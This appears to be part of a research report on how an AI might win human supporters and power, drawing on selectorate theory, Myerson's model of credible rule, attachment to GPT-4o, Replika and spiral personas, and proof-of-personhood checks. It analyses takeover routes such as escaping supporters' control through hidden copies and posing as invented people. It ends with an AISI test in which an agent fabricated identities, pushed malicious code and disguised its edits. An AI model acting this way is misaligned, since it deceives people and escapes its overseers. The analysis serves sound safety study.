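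### How well the theory fits the record

The 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival* tested the theory on a wide range of data and reported strong support. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) found a serious statistical mistake in those tests. Countries with large winning coalitions are usually democracies, so the tests had to separate the effect of coalition size from other effects of democracy. Instead, the book's method attributed everything the two had in common to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 33 of the 70 results they checked either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too high.

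*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) accepts the statistical criticism but not the conclusion, and reports new tests without the faulty method. Coalition size had the predicted effect, and a statistically significant one, on 28 of 31 public and private goods. The claim that leaders with larger coalitions provide more public goods therefore still has support, though that support comes from researchers who developed the theory and have a stake in it.

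These data can hardly test the claim that matters more for an AI, which is that a small W/S makes supporters loyal. The book's measure of W took only five values and its measure of S only three. Clarke and Stone point out that W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99, which made them statistically the same thing. The data therefore can't show that the size of the selectorate has an effect of its own.

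*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* argues that it is often unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the coalition in authoritarian states, because many have no formal rules for changing leaders, or have rules that nobody follows. Membership would be even harder to identify for an AI. An assessor could list the directors who vote on a company's use of an AI system, but could not easily list the people whose support an AI would need to run a country.

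At the Harvard talk, the moderator brought up the Asian "tigers", such as South Korea, which grew rich under dictators with small coalitions. Bueno de Mesquita replied that a leader who fears an uprising may do better by enlarging the coalition, and that growth varies far more from one leader to the next under small coalitions than under large ones. This answer is consistent with the theory but makes it harder to refute, because both good and bad government can then occur under a small coalition.

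### A leader whom no group can punish

In selectorate theory, supporters doubt that a challenger would pay them but assume that the current leader will. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, asks why any leader would pay supporters after winning, when their help is no longer urgent.

His model is an island that yields an income *R* per year to whoever rules it. Challengers turn up at random, on average *L* times a year, and the ruler must defeat each one in battle. A leader with *n* captains who faces a rival with *m* captains wins with probability

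*p* = *n*^*s*/(*n*^*s* + *m*^*s*)

The number *s* determines how much a larger force improves the odds. Fighting costs each captain *c*, and *d* is now the yearly rate at which people discount future income, so a higher *d* means less patience. A captain will fight only for a yearly income of at least

*c*(*d* + *L*)/*p*

Myerson illustrates the model with *R* = 90, *c* = 5, *d* = 0.05, *L* = 0.2 and *s* = 1.5. These numbers don't describe any real country. With *L* at 0.2, a challenger appears about once every five years. When both sides have equal forces, *p* is 0.5 and each captain needs 5 × 0.25/0.5, or 2.5 a year.

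A leader is *absolute*, in Myerson's sense, if each captain deals with him alone and doesn't know how he treats the others. If he cheats one captain, only that captain deserts him, so he saves 2.5 a year and becomes slightly more likely to lose the next battle. With twelve captains on each side, the saving and the added risk exactly balance, so the twelfth captain is only just worth paying. With twenty on each side, each captain makes less difference to the result, and the leader would gain by secretly dropping a few. The captains can work this out in advance, so they don't join. Against rivals with twelve captains, an absolute leader can credibly keep at most about fourteen.

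### Supporters who talk to one another

The leader can recruit more people if his captains meet regularly, as they did at royal courts. A captain he cheats can complain to the others, and the leader may then lose the trust and support of them all. Even a courtier's unexplained absence can warn the rest.

Whether this threat is enough depends on what a leader would gain by cheating everybody. He would keep the full 90 a year until the next challenger arrived and beat him, which is worth 90/(0.05 + 0.2), or 360. If he pays *n* captains *y* each, his rule is worth

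(*R* − *ny*)/(*d* + *L* − *Lp*)

With twelve captains on each side, honest rule is worth 60/0.15, or 400, to the leader, so he keeps his word. Against a rival with twelve, a leader with a court can credibly keep up to about 44 captains. He would choose only about 31, because more would cost him more than they added to his chances. With 31 captains he would win 81 per cent of his battles, compared with about 56 per cent with 14. The court makes him better off because it lets his supporters punish him, which raises the value of his prospects just before a battle from about 235 to about 380.

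If both sides have 30 captains, honest rule is worth 15/0.15, or 100, to the leader, much less than the 360 from cheating everyone, so the captains' threat to stay home during the next battle no longer restrains the leader. Myerson calls a court that can make only this threat *weak*, and one that can remove the leader immediately *strong*. The table shows the most captains each kind of leader could credibly keep with these numbers.

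| What the captains can do | Against 12 rival captains | Against 30 rival captains |
|---|---|---|
| Desert individually | About 14 | None |
| Desert together at the next battle (weak court) | About 44 | None |
| Remove the leader at once (strong court) | About 67 | About 48 |

In this example, competition also leads to 30 captains per leader if every leader can negotiate with his supporters before fighting. A leader without a strong court then can't recruit anyone.

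Myerson supports the model with historical examples but does not test it statistically. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* makes a related argument, that dictatorships run by parties outlast military ones because parties are better at making power-sharing deals believable. Rulers such as Stalin, who terrorised his own court, are the obvious counterexamples, but Myerson treats them as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them. That may be true of Stalin, but it means that, under the model, people could misjudge an AI in the same way.

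### An AI that recruits people one at a time

A chatbot usually talks to each user in private, which puts it in the position of Myerson's absolute leader. This may help an AI persuade people, but it also makes the AI's promises harder to believe. If an AI promises a recruit the finance ministry, the recruit cannot tell whether it has promised the same ministry to fifty others, or whether it paid the people who helped it last year.

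The recruits could solve this by meeting, but meetings are risky for a secret group. Myerson suggests that an organisation like al-Qaeda may depend on a secure base where activists can gather with their leaders. An AI that plotted in secret would have the same difficulty, and its recruits would have an extra reason to meet in person, because the AI could invent supporters who existed only online. An AI that sought power openly, through a party or a company, could let its supporters talk freely.

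Even a completely honest AI might fail to find its first recruit. In Myerson's example, a leader with fewer than seven captains is so likely to lose to a rival with thirty that no one should join him, even if he shares out all the revenue. Each recruit would have to believe that at least six others were joining. A human politician can start with relatives and old friends who would join anyway.

A court also has to be able to hurt the leader. Workers who supported an AI could refuse to help it again or report it to its developer. If they ran its data center, they could switch it off, which would make them a strong court as long as the AI had no copies elsewhere. Supporters who knew the AI only through an app could do little more than stop using it.

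An AI might instead have a court of its own copies, but this would not reassure its human supporters. Myerson notes that a court protects only the people its members regard as their own, so a leader may cheat outsiders without losing the court's trust. If the copies saw humans as outsiders, the AI could break its promises to every human and still keep the copies' support.

### Where the money would come from

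A challenger's most valuable offer to supporters is usually a share of what the state will collect after the challenger wins. An AI could offer this without owning anything, but only people who expected it to win and then keep its word would accept. To pay supporters before winning, it would need someone else's bank account or a company that acted on its instructions.

The AI could also reward supporters with its own work. It might give a supporter the services of a hundred skilled assistants, which could draft her contracts and manage her investments. This is a private good, and the AI could stop providing it as soon as she defected. Its value would depend on the alternatives. If she could hire equally good assistants from an ordinary developer for £100 a month, defecting would cost her only £100 a month.

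A cure for a disease would be worth far more to most people but would inspire less loyalty, because once doctors everywhere knew how to make it, the AI's opponents would benefit as much as its supporters. An AI could use such gifts to win general goodwill, which matters most where it needs the support of millions of voters. If it relied on a small coalition instead, the members would want something that outsiders didn't get.

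Money from AI may reach human leaders first. Kaire (2026) argues in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that new sources of wealth let dictators bring in new allies and weaken established elites. He sees China as the most relevant case, because the state promotes AI firms aligned with Xi Jinping's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. The heads of the favoured firms could become an alternative base of support for Xi, though Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this goes. An AI that helped produce the wealth would not gain supporters this way, because the firms' owners would owe their position to the leader.

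The source of income also affects how a government treats everyone outside the coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that leaders who face a possible revolution may either suppress freedoms such as the freedom of assembly or provide more public goods, depending partly on where their revenue comes from. An AI government funded by its own data centres would be in much the same position as the state living on AI profits that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

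### Escrow and open ledgers

An AI could try to replace a court with a mechanism that makes cheating impossible or at least visible. The simplest is *escrow*, in which an independent party holds money and releases it when someone has met agreed conditions. House buyers and sellers use it so that neither has to trust the other.

In the simplified selectorate case, each of the ten supporters valued the AI's offer at 50 less because they doubted its first payment. An extra 500 in escrow, payable to anyone who changed sides, would make up the difference, but it would not address their fear of being dropped later. To guarantee each of them 100 in every later period, the AI would have to put about 9,000 in escrow at *d* = 0.9. That is nine times the state's revenue in a period, and a challenger with that much money might gain more by spending it another way.

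The escrow agent also has to decide whether a supporter has earned the payment. That is easy if the supporter agreed to deliver a thousand leaflets, but much harder if they agreed to show loyalty in a crisis. No respectable agent would hold money for an illegal seizure of power, and an AI that won power could pressure any agent within its territory. Escrow is therefore most useful for lawful, specific jobs before an AI has power, and least useful for promises about how it will rule.

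An open ledger would cost much less. If every supporter could see each promise and each payment, they would all know when the AI had cheated one of them, even if they never met. Myerson's captains get this information by attending court. The AI would have to record all its promises, including private ones, and supporters would need some assurance that the other names on the ledger belonged to real people.

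However, an open ledger doesn't give supporters the power to punish the AI. At best it creates a weak court, which in Myerson's example works only while rivals have at most about 16 captains. Against stronger rivals, supporters would also need a way to remove the AI.

### Promises written into code

Supporters might prefer to check the AI's promises by reading its code. A short program that pays each supporter a fixed share of the revenue every month could be simple enough for an outside expert to check. The program would make the promise credible if all the revenue passed through it and nobody could alter it. Supporters would have to verify both conditions, and an AI in power could bypass the program by collecting taxes through another account.

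The AI itself would be much harder to inspect. A modern system learns its behaviour in training, so no line of code specifies whether it will keep a promise after winning. Even if inspectors could establish its intentions, supporters would still need to know that the same version would be in charge afterwards. Partial inspection could still help an AI to recruit, since the leaders Melnick and colleagues describe can reassure supporters they plan to drop only because nobody can see their intentions.

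Code could also give supporters the power to remove the AI. Suppose an AI's computers stopped unless seven of its twelve main supporters renewed their approval each month. If it cheated one supporter, it might then lose everything, as it would under a strong court. But the supporters could also use this power to demand more money. In Myerson's model, a court that insists on equal shares for everyone makes each new member expensive. With his numbers, such groups settle at 18 captains instead of 30.

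An AI would have a strong reason to accept an arrangement like this before it won and to escape it afterwards. Escape could be easier for an AI than for a king, because an unnoticed copy of itself on other computers wouldn't need anyone's approval.

### When machines can replace the coalition

The captains in Myerson's model can expect payment because the ruler will need them again. Automation could remove that need. Suppose an AI has twelve human captains, faces rivals with twelve each, and acquires machines worth 60 more captains at no cost. Myerson's model doesn't include machines, but its formulas still apply. If the AI pays the humans the lowest wage that keeps them, its rule is worth about 1,179. If it stops paying all twelve and relies on the machines, its rule is worth about 1,355. Without machines, the figures are 400 and 360, so paying the captains is better. Stopping payment becomes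 the better choice when the machines are worth about 24 captains, twice the human force.

A weak court, whose supporters can only threaten to stop helping, couldn't prevent this, because by then the AI would do better without their help. The supporters would need to be able to remove the AI themselves, even after the machines arrived.

A lack of challengers would have a similar effect. In the original example, an absolute leader who faces a challenge from an equal rival every five years can keep 12 captains. If challenges came every twenty years, he could keep 18, because captains who seldom fight accept lower pay. But if they came every thousand years, he could keep only about one, because he would hardly ever need them. Similarly, an AI that fulfilled a promise of lasting security would have little reason to go on paying its supporters.

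People who foresaw all this would refuse to join or would insist on full payment in advance. The AI could more easily recruit people for short jobs. A contractor who installs a server and receives her fee the same day does not need to trust the AI's promises about next year, and she may not know that she is helping it gain power.

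## Assessing how loyal people are to AI systems

A leader who can't pay supporters may still find people who will help for free. An AI has no family or old friends to turn to, but some people have wept when a company withdrew a chatbot, called one "Master" or tried to spread its message. It is less clear whether they would support an AI the way Myerson's captains support their leader, because people use "loyalty" to mean several different things.

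Suppose a woman talks to the same chatbot every evening. Her tie to it could take four forms:

- *Attachment* means that she would miss it if it disappeared.
- *Deference* means that she does as it says, for example by ending a relationship on its advice.
- *Devotion* means that she gives it a special standing, perhaps as a higher being whose words count for more than a person's.
- *Loyalty* means that she bears costs for it against her own interest, such as risking her job to help it when it can do nothing for her in return.

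A person could defer to an AI system, feel attached to it or be loyal to it without doing the other two. Patients defer to surgeons they aren't attached to, and a widower may grieve for his dog though he never deferred to it. Weber's charismatic leader needs devotion, but a leader who has to win a fight relies on loyalty, because loyal supporters stay when they are no longer paid.

### Attachment to GPT-4o

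GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. In the same announcement, in January 2026, the company gave two weeks' notice that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it went ahead with the removal.

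By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so 0.1 per cent could mean as many as 800,000 people. The share was higher among subscribers, the only users who could choose the model.

Far fewer people took part in the campaign. Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* reported 21,900 signatures in February 2026, about 3 per cent of 800,000, but anyone could sign and the petition had been open since the previous year. A second petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, had 1,196 signatures.

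Two studies used posts on the social network X to examine what the protesters wanted. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covered 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional bond with the model, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Posts complaining of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28 per cent against 15), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Some of the anger was therefore about how the company treated its customers.

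For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used an AI model to classify them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, and 29 per cent users' rights. Of all the posts clear enough to classify, only about 2 per cent were mainly about finding an alternative.

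Both samples consist of people who used a campaign's hashtag, and the average account in Wu's sample posted about ten times. People who didn't mind switching to GPT-5 had no reason to post, so these percentages describe the campaigners, not ChatGPT users in general.

### Companion apps after a change

Companies design companion apps to create attachment. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 users of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. On average, they rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more supportive than their relationship with a close friend, but less so than with a close relative. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn losing various things on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. However, they expected to be no more disappointed at losing Replika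 than at losing their favourite app. The researchers recruited both groups through Replika's online communities, where the most committed users gather.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied, "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 forum posts from that January and February and found that negative posts rose from about 23 a day to about 141. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March the company let anyone who had joined before February restore their old companion.

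The posts came from 3,784 people, about 0.15 per cent of the 2.5 million active users the paper reports for the app. The other users may have been content, or unhappy in private.

Users can sometimes bring a companion back without the company's help. Lai describes Jaime Banks's research on the closure of another app, Soulmate. Some users grieved as if someone had died. Others thought of their companion as portable and tried to recreate it on a different service. A company can withdraw its model, but it has less control over the companion's character, which users can describe to a competitor's chatbot.

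### Deference in real conversations

The best evidence on deference comes from Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and two other institutions. They used Anthropic's model Claude to classify 1.5 million of users' conversations with it from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that users were handing over their judgement. The table gives the number of conversations in each group of moderate or severe cases they analysed. The groups may leave out some cases, and one conversation can appear in several rows.

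| What the user did | Conversations | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Left personal decisions or messages largely to the AI | 13,172 | 88 |
| Let the AI decide what was right or wrong | 7,883 | 53 |
| Showed strong emotional attachment | 4,150 | 28 |
| Had difficulty managing without the AI | 3,850 | 26 |
| Treated the AI as an authority over them | 539 | 4 |

People typically handed over judgement by asking the AI for scripts. Some asked what to write to a romantic interest, sent the reply word for word and came back for the next one. Others asked whether a partner was abusive and accepted the AI's answer. In the conversations that treated the AI as an authority, users most often treated it as an expert or mentor. Some called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions, and a smaller number treated it as divine. A few of these exchanges were role-play, and the 539 conversations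 also include some in which the user insisted on being the master.

Few people in these conversations pushed back, but most were asking for help with something they already wanted. A man who sends a love letter drafted by Claude, for example, is pursuing his own romance. A ruler needs subordinates who follow instructions they dislike, and the study can't show whether he would. It also counts conversations rather than people, so one very dependent user could account for many of them.

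Conversations in which users handed over their judgement received a higher share of positive ratings than usual. Ratings were much lower when users had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret. In the December sample, the researchers found signs in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270, that users had acted against their own values. They consider this a minimum, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

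### Devotion and the spiral groups

In April 2025 some users of GPT-4o began to report that they had "awakened" their chatbot, or that a being had emerged from it. The software engineer Adele Lopez describes these cases in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. The chatbots wrote about recursion, resonance and above all spirals, and the resulting belief became known as *spiralism*. Also in April, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. According to *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026), some members of spiralist communities regard that period as the turning point in their beliefs.

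Nobody has measured how many people were involved. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* reports an uncertain estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, which would be about one for every 80,000 weekly ChatGPT users.

In these cases, TechRepublic reports, long personal exchanges drifted towards AI rights and mysticism, and the chatbots then asked users to spread their message, which some did. The organisation CivAI found that about 30 per cent of the personas it tracked went on to organise a project, such as a community or a manifesto. Users also carried personas from GPT-4o to models made by other companies, including DeepSeek and Google's Gemini.

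Even without any plan, personas whose messages urge people to repost them will become more common than those whose messages don't, just as a chain letter that tells readers to copy it will spread further than one that doesn't.

Followers of Spiralism met on Reddit and Discord, and The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes Rolling Stone's report that many worked together to spread their beliefs. But each user generally had their own AI persona, so no single persona could command them all. The cult researcher Matthew Remski, quoted in the news digest CultNEWS101 (2025), compared the movement to "a shared spiritual hobby".

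Some people came to serious harm, and the word "cult" can make their experiences sound more alike than they were. Yang and Schoenwald interviewed people who had been through episodes of this kind. One had felt called to a task, and some had dismissed their families' worries. They also question "psychosis" as a label for such varied experiences. Michigan Public (2026) spoke to members of a support group, one of whom had believed he was talking to a "digital god". A support group attracts people who have come to see the experience as harmful, while reporters tend to look for the most dramatic believers. Neither source shows how many people were briefly interested in such conversations and then moved on.

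### What people have given up

People show loyalty through what they sacrifice. The table compares the cases on sacrifice and on three other points that would matter to a leader.

| Case | Object of the feeling | Did followers coordinate? | Did the AI ask for anything? | Known costs to followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o protests | A model, or a character tied to it | Yes | No sign of it | Time and public exposure |
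| Replika, 2023 | A personal companion | Partly, in forums | No sign of it | Distress |
| Claude conversations | Mostly the AI itself, sometimes a persona | Unknown | Users did most of the asking | Some damaged relationships |
| Spiral groups | A persona | Yes | Yes, to spread its message | Time, and for some, conflict with family |

The GPT-4o campaigners gave up little to support the model. Signing a petition takes little effort, and the users who, according to TechRadar, talked of cancelling their subscriptions would have saved money. A street protest takes more effort, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported plans for several in February 2026, including at OpenAI's headquarters, but plans don't show that anyone attended. Most campaigners also wanted the model back for their own use, much as television viewers campaign for a cancelled series, and this doesn't show that they would obey the model.

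The greatest losses appear among people whose beliefs had become detached from reality. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users adopted false beliefs that the AI had supported, which led some of them to end relationships or lose money. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who came to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide, and that the user had to kill its employees. Acting on this belief would have been an enormous sacrifice on behalf of AI systems. But the study also records the user's emotional distress and self-harm, and the user needed help. A person in such a crisis is in danger and may endanger others, but would be hard for any leader to direct.

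An experiment could separate loyalty from the wish to keep a useful product. Researchers could give long-term users of a retired model some money to spend on either another month of access or a month of keeping the model running with no one able to talk to it. Paying for access would show that people value the service. Choosing the second option would be much closer to loyalty, because it would benefit only the model, if it benefited anyone. The researchers would need to exclude people in distress, who might feel that they were paying to prevent a death.

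### A following that nobody planned

These cases can look like an early warning because users campaigned for GPT-4o and Replika, and twice got a company to reverse its decision, even though neither system, as far as anyone knows, had a plan to win followers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. A more capable system could also find its most willing users, introduce them to one another and ask them for specific favours.

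An AI seeking power would not need many attached users to support it. If one in a thousand of 800,000 attached users would take a real risk for a model, it would have 800 supporters. The one-in-a-thousand rate is hypothetical, and most of the 800 would have nothing the AI could use. Myerson's captains bring fighting strength, which a typical ChatGPT subscriber cannot offer. An engineer who controls access to a data centre would be more useful than all the rest, but none of these studies measures how attached such people are.

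On the opposite reading, most of this attachment is private and scattered, and a company can withdraw the model people are attached to. The retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 supports this. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement and then declined, while the model stayed retired. OpenAI also had influence while GPT-4o was still available. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Someone who thought she was confiding in GPT-4o might therefore have been talking to another model.

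A company's control over its models has limits. OpenAI retired GPT-4o only on its second attempt, after six months in which most users had moved to newer models, and a company facing a sudden emergency might not have six months. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* also said that outside developers could still use the model through their own software. No company can recall a model it has published for anyone to download, as DeepSeek has done with some of its models. Users had already helped the spiral personas move between companies' models.

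Present evidence favours the second reading for systems that a company controls. People show plenty of attachment to these systems, some deference and a little devotion, but researchers have measured almost no loyalty. The developer is also better placed than the AI to exploit these feelings, because it decides whether the companion stays available, what it costs and what it says. A company could ask users to lobby against a law that threatened their chatbot, and many might agree, even if the chatbot had no goals of its own.

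## Checking whether an AI could pass as a person

People who would refuse to follow an AI might follow one they believed to be human. An AI using a human name could recruit helpers, write to officials or join a public debate, and few people would think to ask who had built it. Passing as a person in a short text exchange is no longer hard. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people had trouble telling whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

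However, gaining power takes more than one conversation. A persona needs a history before many people will rely on it, and some services require proof that a person is behind the account.

### Why people distrust new names

A persona can build a reputation without a legal identity. Bitcoin's creator won a following as "Satoshi Nakamoto" without revealing a real name. The political theorist Alfred Moore (2018) argues that a pseudonym can support a limited kind of accountability if it stays the same over time. A new persona, however, has no reputation to lose.

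In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyse what happens when anyone can escape a bad reputation by freely changing names. They describe a woman who joined an online eating-disorder group and invented an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy. When the members found her out, she moved to other groups with new stories. In another group, for parents of premature babies, an impostor did so much damage that members began checking whether newcomers were really parents, and this suspicion put some newcomers off.

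In their model, players meet a random partner in each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up what each name has done before, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old cheat with a new name. If players had to keep their names, the threat of punishment would make nearly everyone cooperate. But if they can change names whenever they like and people treat newcomers well, a player can cheat in every round under a new name and never be punished.

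Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning they tolerate occasional exploitation by established players in order to become established themselves. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. Honest newcomers therefore suffer because they can't be told apart from dishonest ones. In practice, the dues are often milder. New sellers on eBay had to accept lower prices, and newcomers who traded playing cards online had to send their card first.

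### What a new name must give up

Suppose one player in ten leaves the game each round and a new player takes their place. An established player who cheats gains 1 immediately. She then has a 90 per cent chance of staying for the next round, where she must start again as a newcomer. She gains nothing overall by cheating if newcomers do worse than established players by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

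Let *q* be the chance that an established player exploits a newcomer when they meet. In a large population without mistakes, the average payoffs in a round are:

- established player: 1 + 0.1*q*, because one partner in ten is a newcomer to exploit
- newcomer: 1 − 1.8*q*, because nine partners in ten are established, and exploitation turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1

The difference is 1.9*q*, which reaches 1.11 when *q* is about 0.58, so established players must exploit newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings. A newcomer can then expect to lose about 0.05 in the first round, while an established player can expect to gain about 1.06.

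### Patience and many accounts

Patience alone would make an AI slightly easier to deter in this model. If only one player in a hundred left each round, the gap would need to be only 1.01, because a cheat would almost certainly still be there to pay the dues again. But dues of this size deter only small betrayals. If an established name let its holder steal 50, a cheat could pay dues of 1.11 to get one and still come out far ahead.

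Requiring members to put in time before they are trusted also deters an AI less than a person. As a made-up example, suppose that winning a position of trust in an organisation takes 200 hours of unpaid work, succeeds one time in a hundred and would let a dishonest member steal £100,000. The average gain from trying is £1,000. A person whose time is worth £20 an hour would give up £4,000 worth of time, so she wouldn't try. Running an AI at £1 an hour would cost only £200, which is less than the average gain.

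The AI could also make a hundred attempts at once, for £20,000. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63 per cent. Adler and colleagues expect AI agents to have a large advantage in patience and in the number of deceptions they can run in parallel, although in 2024 they called their example speculative.

If dues are paid in money, running several accounts in parallel saves nothing, because dues are owed on each one. The attempts are probably not independent either, since a moderator who caught one copy might soon recognise the rest. Higher fees would deter more cheats, but Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to restrain rich players can keep poor ones out altogether.

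An AI might instead acquire a name that already has a history. Friedman and Resnick cite a model in which people trade names, and the trading makes a good record less informative but not worthless.

### What the main checks prove

If each person could have only one name in a community, a cheat could not return as a newcomer, and nobody would need to exploit newcomers. In 2008, the computer scientists Ford and Strauss proposed that people collect such names by all turning up in person at "pseudonym parties". Unlike most checks in use today, these parties were meant to provide *proof of personhood*, which shows that an account belongs to one real human, ideally without revealing which one.

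| Check | What passing it shows | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Puzzles for humans** | Someone or something solved the puzzle | AI could already solve many of them in 2024 |
| **Document and face checks** | A face on camera appears to match an identity document | In wide use, though AI can imitate faces and documents |
| **World ID** | A person with a previously unregistered iris signed up | About 18 million people by April |
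| **EU wallets** | A state vouches for the holder's identity, or for one fact such as age | Due on 24 December, with most countries late |
| **Personhood credentials** | An issuer believes the holder is a real person to whom it has given no other credential | A proposal, with some related schemes |

Puzzles such as reading distorted letters worked only while software was bad at them. Face checks have the same problem. The Indian Express's *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents* reports that in 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. Governments still rely on these checks. Biometric Update's *Biometrics benchmarks and national ID rollouts show where investment matters* reports that the British government's login service has awarded a contract worth up to £45 million for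 biometric identity checks.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind World ID. An orb-shaped device photographs a person's irises, and the person receives a digital credential. By April 2026 almost 18 million people in about 160 countries had done this, or roughly one person in 450 worldwide, according to MPost's *Introducing The New World ID*. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reported 450 million users in June, but this was probably the number of times people had used their credentials. The company had just laid off staff and planned to shrink its operations in most countries.

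The EU's digital identity wallet is a phone app for storing official documents. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that every member state must offer one by 24 December 2026, and that some private companies must accept it a year later. In October, only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they were ready to launch on time, according to El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026). Six others had test versions, 17 were still working on theirs, and Bulgaria admitted it would be late.

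Italy made its digital identity wallet available to the public in November. But Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* found no national wallet on the European Commission's list of certified ones, and one expert thought formal certification might take until late 2027. In December, a Latvian official said that almost no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

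Companies can also have EU wallets, so a wallet alone doesn't show that a human is present. A service that requires a human has to ask for a credential that only humans can hold.

### Proving personhood without giving a name

Friedman and Resnick explain one method with an envelope and carbon paper. Ana writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with the carbon paper and signs the outside. A registrar recognises her signature, confirms that she has never asked for a name before, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the registrar's signature onto the letter. Ana then takes out the letter and shows it to an online forum as proof that the registrar has approved the name.

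The registrar knows that Ana has a name but not what it is, and the forum's operators see the name without knowing it is hers. Encryption can replace the envelope. Ana should wait before using the name, because a registrar who saw a new name appear minutes after her visit could guess it was hers.

Adler and colleagues want one credential to work with many services. In a simplified version, Ana's phone could hold a secret number that an issuer has certified. When she joins a forum, the phone combines the secret with the forum's name to calculate a label. It also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that the label comes from a certified secret without revealing the secret. If Ana tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same label, so the forum can refuse. A dating site would receive a different label. Even if the forum, the dating site and the issuer pooled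 their records, they could not use the credential to connect her accounts.

Adler and colleagues say AI cannot turn up in person or break strong encryption, and the proposal relies on both limits. An issuer that accepted a video call instead of a visit would lose the first protection. Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but someone with credentials from five issuers could open five accounts on any service that accepted all of them.

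### Where the checks stop working

A credential shows that a real person obtained it, but that person may lend or sell it, becoming a human front. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire, or asking holders to prove from time to time that they are still the original owners. These measures work better against theft than against a willing lender, who can turn up for every renewal. Credentials would still make deception more expensive. If each lender wanted £50, a thousand accounts would cost £50,000, and any of the lenders might reveal the scheme.

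An account may also belong to a real person who posts an AI's ideas. Users willingly spread messages for their spiral personas, and many of these users could have passed any check of personhood.

People can take part in most of public life without proving that they are human. They can email a legislator, start a newsletter or comment on a news story. Adler and colleagues cite a study in which legislators were almost as likely to answer emails drafted by AI as emails drafted by people. An AI trying to influence a debate could therefore avoid places with strict checks. It would need to pass such checks mainly to open a bank account or hold a post that requires a verified person.

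### False identities in a British test

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to pass as several people at once during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, which measured how well seven AI models could solve cybersecurity challenges. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

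In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press for approval from the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

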